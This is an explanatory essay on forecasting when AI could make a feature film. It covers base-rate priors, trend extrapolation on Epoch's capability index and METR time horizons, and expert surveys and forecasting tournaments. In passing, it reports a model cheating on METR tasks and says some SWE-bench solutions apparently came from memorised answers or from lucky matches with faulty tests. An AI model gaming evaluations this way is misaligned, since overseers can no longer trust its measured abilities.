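The film's N = 10 still needs to be justified by a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. If a share q of those cases succeeded within k years, then N = 1 + k(1 − q)/q. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers: if researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years, then N = 61.

Davidson's reference classes for AGI gave a wide range of starting probabilities. He derived a cautious figure of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 from 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had taken a median of 75 years to reach. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggested less than 1/130. A notable open mathematical conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved per year of research. This last class had the best data, but Davidson considered it the least relevant. He settled on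 about 1/300, called all of his arguments fairly weak, and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

Applied to the film, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives about a 4% chance by the end of 2028, and 1/170 gives about 1%. The reference classes behind these figures are too pessimistic for a product whose parts are already on sale. A closer comparison is Scott Alexander's bet on image generation, which took three years from setting the terms to a win that the judge accepted. If a feature film takes three times as long, the median is nine years and N is 10. But one case is too few to make a reference class, and people looking for comparisons are more likely to remember goals that were reached. Davidson noted the same bias in his list of 11 successes.

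### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

The film could also arrive early if video generation suddenly improved much faster than it has in the past. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured such jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record stood at 600 after rising by two units a year, and a new machine reached 800 five years later, the gain would equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that had passed gives a jump of 95 years.

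AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. Many of the jumps appeared in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. With those set aside, 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a clear jump of a century or more. Ten events caused all of these jumps. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat 32% as a loose upper limit. The two AI trends in the study, the chess ratings of computer programs and the error rate in image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

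*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on LessWrong, tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 had undergone a big jump and guessed that a third of those, or 8% of the list, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. For a technology that jumps at some point, the chance of the jump coming in a given year is roughly 1%. The author then adjusted the figures for AI, without claiming a principled method, to a 30% chance that it ever has a large, clear jump and, if it does, a 2% chance in each year. Together these give about a 1% chance over the film's two years. One commenter objected that almost any invention can look continuous with enough digging, and that what matters is whether the people affected saw it coming.

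Steady progress can also produce sudden arrivals, so the film could arrive suddenly even if the chance of a jump is only 1%. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aircraft had been improving gradually for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until a plane could fly roughly 1,600 miles. The speed of early intercontinental missiles jumped for a similar reason, because a missile has to travel very fast to reach another continent.

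The film question has the same kind of threshold, because a system that holds a story together for 40 minutes gets no credit. Four years without a film are therefore weak evidence of how close the models are. Measuring jumps in years also makes them rarer in a fast-moving field. Another commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that a secret American project costing $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power. AI Impacts' study would not count that as a jump, but it would easily be enough to settle a question with two years left.

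### What went wrong with biological anchors

A forecaster who finds these methods too crude can build a detailed model instead. The best-known example is the biological anchors report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, from the early 2020s. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system as capable as a person, using guesses based on biology, such as the computation in a human brain or in the whole of animal evolution. She then estimated how quickly developers were gaining usable computing power and calculated when they would have enough. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

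According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), much of Cotra's model held up. Progress did come mainly from more computing power, and her estimates of companies' spending and the falling price of chips were close. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers reduce the computing needed to train an equally good model. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%.

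Most of that estimate came from one paper, which found that matching a 2012 image-recognition model took 44 times less computing in 2019, a gain of about 72% a year. Cotra lowered the rate further because researchers had been working directly on that narrow task, and she expected slower gains on a broad one. Later research found that the rate can vary tenfold with the task and is slower where the easy gains are gone, as they were for matching a 2012 model but not for improving the most advanced models. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's three other main components.

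Smaller errors pointed in the same direction, and they compounded because the model multiplies its inputs together. Astral Codex Ten gives the expected growth in effective computing power as 3.6 times a year and the actual growth as 10.7 times. The first figure may be a slip, since the same essay gives 3.6 as the measured growth in raw computing. *Takeoff speeds update*, a LessWrong post that revises a later model by Davidson, gives about 2.5 times expected and 12 times measured. Astral Codex Ten puts the required increase at roughly twelve powers of ten, which would take about 30 years at 2.5 times a year and 11 years at 12 times a year.

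Critics had mostly attacked the strange biological guesses, which turned out to matter little. The highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one would barely have changed the result. With corrected growth rates, Davidson's version of the model gives AGI in about 2030. There is no outcome yet to check either forecast against, so the retrospective compares the old one with current opinion and measured inputs.

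Cotra let readers change the inputs, but the model still gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model should have used ranges instead of single values for several important inputs. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test influential models in this way and compare their predictions with what happens.

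The film example needs the same check. If effort grows by half each year instead of doubling, the 67% in the table falls to 42%, and if effort triples each year, it rises to 87%. Nobody has measured how fast total effort on video generation is growing, so the most striking numbers in the table depend on its least supported assumption.

### Are such priors empty?

Some critics think these calculations only disguise ignorance. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a LessWrong explanation of Davidson's framework, called the framework "useless" and argued that research has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects to the uniform prior itself, because many processes rarely succeed, so a probability between 0 and 0.0001 is more plausible than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Arbital's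 *Laplace's Rule of Succession* adds that "always" and "never" deserve extra weight from the start. A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule treats attempts as independent, although later attempts should be more likely to succeed as technology improves.

These objections are strongest against Laplace's original rule, and Davidson accepts several of them. His central estimate gives a 10% weight to AGI being impossible. He also concedes that the model's near-term forecasts are too high, because they ignore how far current systems fall short of the goal. But he replies that the framework does not need research to be a series of independent trials. He compared it with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. That model gave a much lower chance of success at first, but after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of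 two. This is less reassuring for the film, which has only a four-year record and also seems to need several abilities at once.

The inputs to a prior come from judgement, and Davidson's range for AGI by 2036 runs from 1% to 18%. But a forecaster who refuses to write down a prior still has one, and other people cannot examine it. Astral Codex Ten makes a related point about critics who dismissed Cotra's forecast because it was uncertain. They took the uncertainty as a reason to expect AGI later than she forecast, but her forecast turned out to be too late, not too early.

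The record so far can also help choose between priors. In the table, four years without a film are 11 times as probable under the second rule as under the third, so the third deserves much less trust. Davidson combines rules by multiplying each rule's initial weight by the probability of the failures so far under that rule. If the four film rules start with equal weights, the combined chance of a film by the end of 2028 is 34%. If the two calendar-year rules together start with nine-tenths of the weight, because returns to effort probably diminish, the chance is 19%.

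A starting probability of about 20% is therefore reasonable for the film, though another forecaster could defend 13% or 30%. None of these figures accounts for what current video models can do.

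## Extending measured trends in text and video generation

The starting probability of about 20% for the film is based only on how long people have tried without success. Measurements of the models can improve this estimate if people have run the same test on successive models for several years. Forecasters can calculate a date from such measurements for text models, but almost none exist for video models. This section therefore explains the method using text models, then covers how much of it applies to the film.

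### Fitting a line and solving for a date

The forecaster chooses a series of scores, converts them to a scale on which steady progress makes a straight line, fits the line and finds when it reaches the threshold. If the latest score is y₀ at time t₀ and the line rises by r a year, it reaches the threshold y* at t₀ + (y* − y₀)/r. The forecaster then widens the range of dates to allow for factors the line leaves out.

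The choice of scale can change a forecast a great deal. Durations such as METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, tend to grow exponentially, so they need a logarithmic scale. If a horizon grows from 2 hours to 16 hours in a year, extending a straight line through the raw hours gives a forecast of 30 hours a year later, while extending one through the logarithms gives 128 hours.

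Percentages need a different treatment because they can't pass 100. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in a year. A straight line predicts 80% after another year and an impossible 110% after two. The usual remedy is to fit the line to the logit of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. The logit rises from −1.39 to 0 in the first year, so the line reaches 1.39 after another year and 2.77 after two, which correspond to scores of 80% and 94%. The straight line reaches 99% about 20 months after the 50% score, while the logit line takes about 40 months.

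The logit also assumes that a perfect score is possible. On SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests may limit an honest model to about 84%, the forecaster should use ln(s/(0.84 − s)) instead. With the same two scores, 20% and then 50%, this raises the forecast time to reach 80% from 12 months to 20. Multiple-choice tests need an adjustment at the low end, since guessing among four options already earns 25%.

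### Putting benchmarks on a common scale

Most benchmarks wear out within a few years, which leaves each one with a short series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many short series into a long one. Epoch AI carried out the work with two co-authors from Google DeepMind, which paid for it. The method gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

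score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve that undoes the logit. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, GPT-5, at 2.65 on the original scale, would score 33%. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, their scores on this benchmark would be 60% after one year, 82% after two and 93% after three. Capability rises by the same amount every year, but the score rises by 27 points, then 22, then 11. Someone looking only at the benchmark could conclude that progress was slowing.

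Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without taking the same test, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. The fit uses neither release dates nor computing power, so the roughly straight rise in capability over time comes from the scores rather than being assumed. The estimates predicted METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match), and better than most individual benchmarks did.

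The weakest assumption is that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models did better on the photograph test. They also warn that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Forecasts of when models will master those benchmarks are therefore likely to be too late.

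The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. The units are arbitrary, so a score means little on its own, but Epoch publishes curves that convert scores into expected results on particular benchmarks. A forecaster can use these curves to estimate how a model scoring 180 would perform on each one.

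### When will the index reach 180?

Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 on its index in September 2026, 13 points short of 180. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, came out. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra, the rise averaged about 16 points a year. Gaining 13 points would take 339 days at the slower rate and 297 at the faster one, so the extended trend reaches 180 between late June and early August 2027.

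A range of six weeks is far too narrow. The starting value has already changed, as Lee puts Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so a model's score can shift when results for other models arrive. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 153.99 in Epoch AI's analysis of the acceleration in progress but 153.06 in the newer table of records. If Astra scores 166, the rise since GPT-5 also falls from 16 points a year to 15. A one-point revision therefore changes both numbers in the formula and delays the crossing by about six weeks.

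| Score in early September 2026 | Points a year | Index reaches 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 167 | 16 | late June 2027 |
| 167 | 14 | early August 2027 |
| 166 | 18 | mid-June 2027 |
| 166 | 16 | mid-July 2027 |
| 166 | 14 | early September 2027 |
| 166 | 13 | start of October 2027 |
| 166 | 8 | early June 2028 |

The rates of 13 and 18 are the ends of the 90% interval in Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard, which gave a central rate of 15.5 in December 2025. The rate of 8 is how fast the index rose before April 2024.

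Starting from the latest record also makes the forecast slightly too early, because record scores often reflect some luck in the measurement as well as real ability. An ordinary least-squares line through the 13 records in Epoch AI's table, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14.2 points a year. It is at about 165 in early September 2026, slightly below Astra's score, and reaches 180 in mid-September 2027.

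Two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index, and a forecast made in December should start from the higher-scoring one. This may not move the crossing date much, because at 14 points a year the index should have risen from 166 to about 169.5 by early December anyway. If the leader scores 169.5, the date stays the same, and each point above that brings it forward by 26 days.

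Measurement error adds about 71 days of uncertainty either way, because the 90% intervals for recent models in the table of records extend about 3 points on either side and the trend rises 15.5 points a year. Varying the rate from 13 to 18 moves the crossing date by roughly 54 days either way. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(71² + 54²), or about 89 days. The 90% interval then runs from early May to late October 2027, assuming that the trend continues. The 13 records also came an average of 53 days apart, with a longest gap of 104 days, so the trend line could reach 180 a month or two before any model does.

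The trend may also change, as it did recently. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130, a forecaster using the earlier rate would have expected 150 in December 2026. GPT-5 reached that score in August 2025, 16 months sooner. A 90% interval based on the scatter of points around the old line would probably have excluded that date.

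Ho and colleagues ran an easier version of this test. They fitted a line to the data available at the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's data, and the line was only slightly too low. They chose that date because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. One such test is little evidence of how often trends break, and it is also hard to tell at the time whether a trend has broken. In the same researchers' simulations, their method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of the simulations where the rate had not changed.

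It seems reasonable to forecast that the index will reach 180 in about September 2027 (median), with an 80% interval from about March 2027 to mid-2028. The early end allows for another acceleration like the one in 2024, and the late end allows for a return to the earlier rate. Both ends depend on judgement, because no formula gives the chance that the next two years will differ from the last two.

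The threshold is also less meaningful than its precision suggests. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that conversion, a model at 180 could handle tasks about seven times as long as Astra can. However, when Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. The index also averages over uneven abilities. Lee gives Astra 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

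### How METR's doubling times move a date

METR's time horizon is in units that are easier to interpret, but forecasts of when it will cross a threshold are even less certain. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for models released since 2023. Both estimates use the same tasks and differ only in how far back the fit goes. Ho and colleagues also report an earlier METR finding that the doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four during 2024. Horizons grow about 17-fold in a year at a doubling time of 89 days, 7-fold at 131 days, and 3-fold at seven months.

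Suppose the threshold is 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks, at a 50% success rate. METR's usual estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, is 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Going from 11.3 hours to 160 takes log₂(160/11.3), or about 3.8, doublings. From 5 hours it takes 5 doublings, and from 40 hours it takes 2.

| Doubling time | Starting from 40 hours | Starting from 11.3 hours | Starting from 5 hours |
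|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 |
| Four months | March 2027 | October 2027 | March 2028 |
| 131 days | March 2027 | November 2027 | April 2028 |
| Seven months | September 2027 | October 2028 | June 2029 |

Starting from 11.3 hours, a doubling time of 131 days instead of 89 delays the forecast date by five months. The uncertainty about GPT-5.6 Sol's starting value matters more, because it spreads the date over nearly nine months at the shortest doubling time and 13 months at 131 days. If METR had counted the model's cheating as success, the model would already have passed the threshold by July.

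METR has also changed its tasks, and the two versions aren't quite on the same scale. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that ratio, a four-month doubling time on the old tasks would become 3.3 months on the new ones without any change in the models. Part of an apparent acceleration could therefore come from joining results from the two versions into one series. A comparison of seven models can reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models.

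A time horizon given in weeks can mean 40-hour working weeks or weeks counted around the clock. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their published formula converts their central capability estimate of about 4.4 units to roughly 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks or 11 round-the-clock weeks. The 17-week forecast therefore seems to use round-the-clock weeks, although it doesn't match the formula exactly. A reader who assumed working weeks would underestimate the horizon by a factor of four, or about eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

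### How much independent evidence supports the trends

Several published trends that point the same way may share most of their data. Costa set out to forecast capability milestones but concluded that the public record couldn't support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. Costa's resulting audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Predicting ability from computing power, as Cotra did, requires measures of both for the same systems. Only seven of the 62 have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

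All 35 systems whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have a compute estimate but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon, but 19 lack a compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. Compute estimates are therefore missing for the most advanced models. A line through the seven systems with both figures can't separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms or longer reasoning at the time of use, even if the line looks smooth.

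The sources are also concentrated, with 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results on capability or its effects (73%) coming from METR's time horizon programme. Costa calculates that the whole set is about as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally represented sources. The 52 measurements use the same tasks and the same way of fitting a horizon, so an error in either would affect all of them. They are useful, but they are not 52 independent confirmations that AI is improving at a particular speed. The sample grew out of an attempt to study computing power and capability and doesn't cover the whole field, so the percentages would be different for the field as a whole. The conclusion about the seven systems is harder to dismiss, because a forecaster needs those joint records whatever else the field publishes.

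Costa also found that the choice of scale can create or remove an apparent difference in progress between tests. Six systems in the audit have scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a logit scale, a gain on MMLU corresponds to an almost equal gain on MMLU-Pro, with a slope of 0.98. The slope is 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on logarithms. A forecaster who reported only the logarithmic slope could claim that models were improving about twice as fast on the harder test.

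Commercial rankings can change even faster than research benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis published three versions of its index within about a week in September 2026, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster, describes:

| Index version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

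The company had dropped a test on which models were nearing the maximum score, added harder ones and raised the share of secret questions from 20% to 45%. These changes were sensible, but a plot of the published numbers would show Fable 5.1 losing 13 points and its lead in a week, although neither model had become worse. A forecaster should use one version throughout or convert the old scores to the new version's scale, which requires enough models tested on both.

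### Video has no comparable series

None of these methods gives a date for the film, because video has no long series of scores with a fixed meaning. The nearest equivalent is the blind preference score, often called an Elo rating. People compare two clips made from the same prompt and choose the better one without knowing which models made them. A formula then turns their choices into ratings. Under the usual formula, a model rated d points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

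Only the differences between ratings matter in that formula. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating can't show whether even the best model makes good video. A new model rated 100 points above last year's leader has improved by that amount in viewers' eyes, but the rating doesn't measure how far its video is from the quality of a released film. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of its index for a related reason, since its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

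Including professional footage in the comparisons would partly solve this. If viewers saw clips from released films mixed in with the AI clips, the films would also get a rating, and a forecaster could measure how quickly the models were approaching it. The film question's blind test makes the same kind of comparison with whole films, because a model that can match a director for ten seconds could still fail to do so for an hour.

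Clip length has a fixed meaning and a natural logarithmic scale, but it measures only one of the abilities needed to make a film. In late 2026, video models typically generate clips of 15 to 30 seconds. An 80-minute film is 160 to 320 times as long, which takes 7.3 to 8.3 doublings. To generate it in one piece by the end of 2028, developers would have to double the maximum length every three to three and a half months, which seems unlikely. However, a model doesn't need to generate clips that long, because a system can make a film out of many short ones. Nor would that ability be sufficient, since a model could produce 80 continuous minutes in which the hero's face keeps changing.

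Quality ratings keep a fixed scale only as long as the panel and its standards stay the same. Surge AI's raters couldn't agree about a bell in a single still picture, and judging a plot requires many more decisions. Costa recommends statistical models that separate how severe a rater is from how good the output is, which works only if some raters judge both old and new clips. A series of video ratings would also need some of the same prompts every year and a record of which model version made each clip.

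For still images, a better measure is how often people can identify AI-generated ones. In December 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised tests in which American adults were correct about 71% of the time for images from early versions of Midjourney and 54% of the time for images from models released since 2025. Guessing would give 50%, a fixed reference point that an Elo rating lacks. Accuracy is already near 50% and can't stay much below it for long, so this test will barely measure further gains in image models.

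The result suggests that the realism of a single frame is no longer the main obstacle to making the film. Each of the 115,200 frames in an 80-minute film at 24 frames a second could look real while the characters and plot made no sense together. A more useful measure would be modeled on METR's time horizon. Researchers could ask systems for scenes of increasing length, such as 10 seconds, one minute and five minutes, and find the length at which viewers who don't know the source judge half of the scenes to be as coherent as professional ones. If that length doubled steadily over several years, a forecaster could extend the trend to 80 minutes with the same arithmetic as before. A series that started now would have only two years of data by the deadline.

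Trends in text matter for part of the film problem because a language model can write the screenplay, plan the shots and check the results. At 14 points a year, the ECI would be near 199 at the end of 2028. That would put the best text models about as far ahead of Astra as Astra is ahead of the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Systems that call a video model thousands of times will probably also have more computing power, since Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If both trends continue, planning and retrying are unlikely to be the obstacle. Neither trend shows whether video models will keep faces, places and performances steady for 80 minutes, or whether an automatic check will detect when they don't. Together, the trends justify a forecast slightly above the 20% starting probability, but not a specific date.

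## Using surveys, tournaments and prediction markets

A forecaster who has reached a figure slightly above 20% for the film should check whether other people's forecasts of AI milestones disagree with it. Researchers answer surveys, usually with nothing at stake. Tournament entrants compete for prizes or rankings, and traders in prediction markets bet on the outcome. The weight a forecast deserves depends on who made it, how the organisers combined the answers and how accurate earlier answers were.

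### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, so its newest forecast is nearly two years old.

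Respondents give several points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. AI Impacts fits a lopsided probability curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and combines the curves into one. The individual curves in *2022 AI expert survey results* differ so much that, for almost any date and probability, at least one respondent roughly agreed. The pooled date is therefore the middle of a very wide spread.

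AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for its latest survey and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find addresses. But Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about the field.

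Differences in wording have changed the answers more than eight years of AI progress has. In 2016 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. It considered this another way of asking about HLMI, but the answer was 2138 rather than 2061. In December 2024 the two answers were still 56 years apart, at 2098 and 2042, and the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay grading the earlier surveys, Alexander suggests that most respondents had no worked-out view and formed one on the spot. The respondents also contradicted themselves on much simpler tasks, such as classifying images, which they gave AI an even chance of doing by 2020 in one question format and by 2026 in another.

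People asked when AI will make a film and when it will replace everyone who works on one would probably give equally inconsistent dates. None of the 32 milestones in the 2016 and 2022 surveys was a film, but several involved writing, music or video:

| Milestone | Even chance by (2016 survey) | Even chance by (2022 survey) | Reached by 2023, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for a high school history class | 2023 | 2025 | Yes |
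| Novel that becomes a *New York Times* best-seller | 2046 | 2032 | No |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | No |
| Song indistinguishable from one by Taylor Swift | 2026 | 2027 | No |
| New view of a scene, built from a video of it | 2026 | 2027 | Unclear (his tables disagree) |

The 2016 respondents were exactly right about the essay milestone. The 2022 respondents, surveyed about three months before ChatGPT's release, forecast a date two years later. Across all 32 milestones, Alexander judged the 2016 group too early six times and too late six times, and the 2022 group too late nine times and never too early.

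That count is unfair to the 2022 group. The earliest date on its list was 2024 and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no forecast could yet have turned out too early. Better evidence against the group is that respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. Well-calibrated forecasters would expect about three such surprises among 32 milestones. Some of the eight had already happened before the survey. An AI system had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected that level of play in 2027.

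Alexander thinks people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who thinks a task is hard but possible may answer "six years" in any year. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if everyone had given the same number of years both times. This habit is harmless when progress is slow, but it makes forecasts too late when progress is fast.

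The newer forecasts for creative work are closer together. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the pooled answers gave at least an even chance that AI would create a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's by 2028. In June 2026 AI Digest listed a 71% chance of an AI-created song in the Billboard Global 200, apparently by January 2029, and a 59% chance of AI-written books on the *New York Times* fiction best-seller list, apparently by January 2031. The book date is slightly earlier than the 2022 researchers' date for a best-selling novel and about 15 years earlier than the 2016 date.

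Some surveys question the same experts repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such panel, called LEAP. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gives a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outperforms any software engineer. A commenter on the announcement argued that the institute had misreported the answers to this question, so the figure needs checking against the original wording. An average can also hide strong disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of experts in a 2025 survey thought it 81% likely that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30%.

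### Tournaments on benchmark scores

Surveys of distant events take decades to check, but a forecast of next year's test score can be checked in a year. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants forecast the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results:

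| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Low pay may have contributed, since prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and so may Hypermind's software, which limited how wide an interval people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

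The miss on MATH also depended on a single day. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, a result published on the day the forecasts were due to be settled. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. The miss is still informative, because a good forecast interval would have allowed for a jump that was about to happen.

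A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranked Metaculus's crowd and himself at the top, followed by the AI experts in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, that tournament's superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and finally Hypermind. The ranking rests on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts along with the others. The tournament had asked only about 2024 and 2030, so he judged its entrants against Metaculus's newer forecast instead of an actual result.

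The later results supported him on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that the organisers could settle by then. The tournament's 169 experts and superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2022, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons. On three language benchmarks and gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the AI experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, where AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

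This could mean that experts understand their own field, but climate experts were also optimistic about climate technology, and they were wrong. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and across the 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The four AI questions also depend largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test than four.

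The median of many forecasts is usually much more accurate than a favourite expert's forecast. In this tournament, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly, which favours trend lines. For benchmark scores, though, extending a measured trend remains the baseline that a panel of forecasters has to beat.

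### The 2025 AI Digest survey

By 2025 people who followed AI closely had become much better at forecasting benchmark results. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI later analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran (after OpenAI's o3) | Median forecast | Result |
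|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents predicted large gains on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and their forecasts were almost exact. The Cybench forecast was the worst, missing by 20 points. Some respondents had ignored the trend because the tasks looked hard. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, since these would suggest that the companies' models could help with cyberattacks. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but that score was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the miss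 to more than 12 points.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but faulty problems in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Epoch AI's analyst doubted that they explained the result. OpenAI's later audit, however, implies that a model solving the problems honestly could score at most about 84%, which is below the forecast. Yet the many models Epoch AI had tested had collectively solved 87% of the problems. If the 84% ceiling is right, some of those solutions must have come from memory or from lucky matches with faulty tests.

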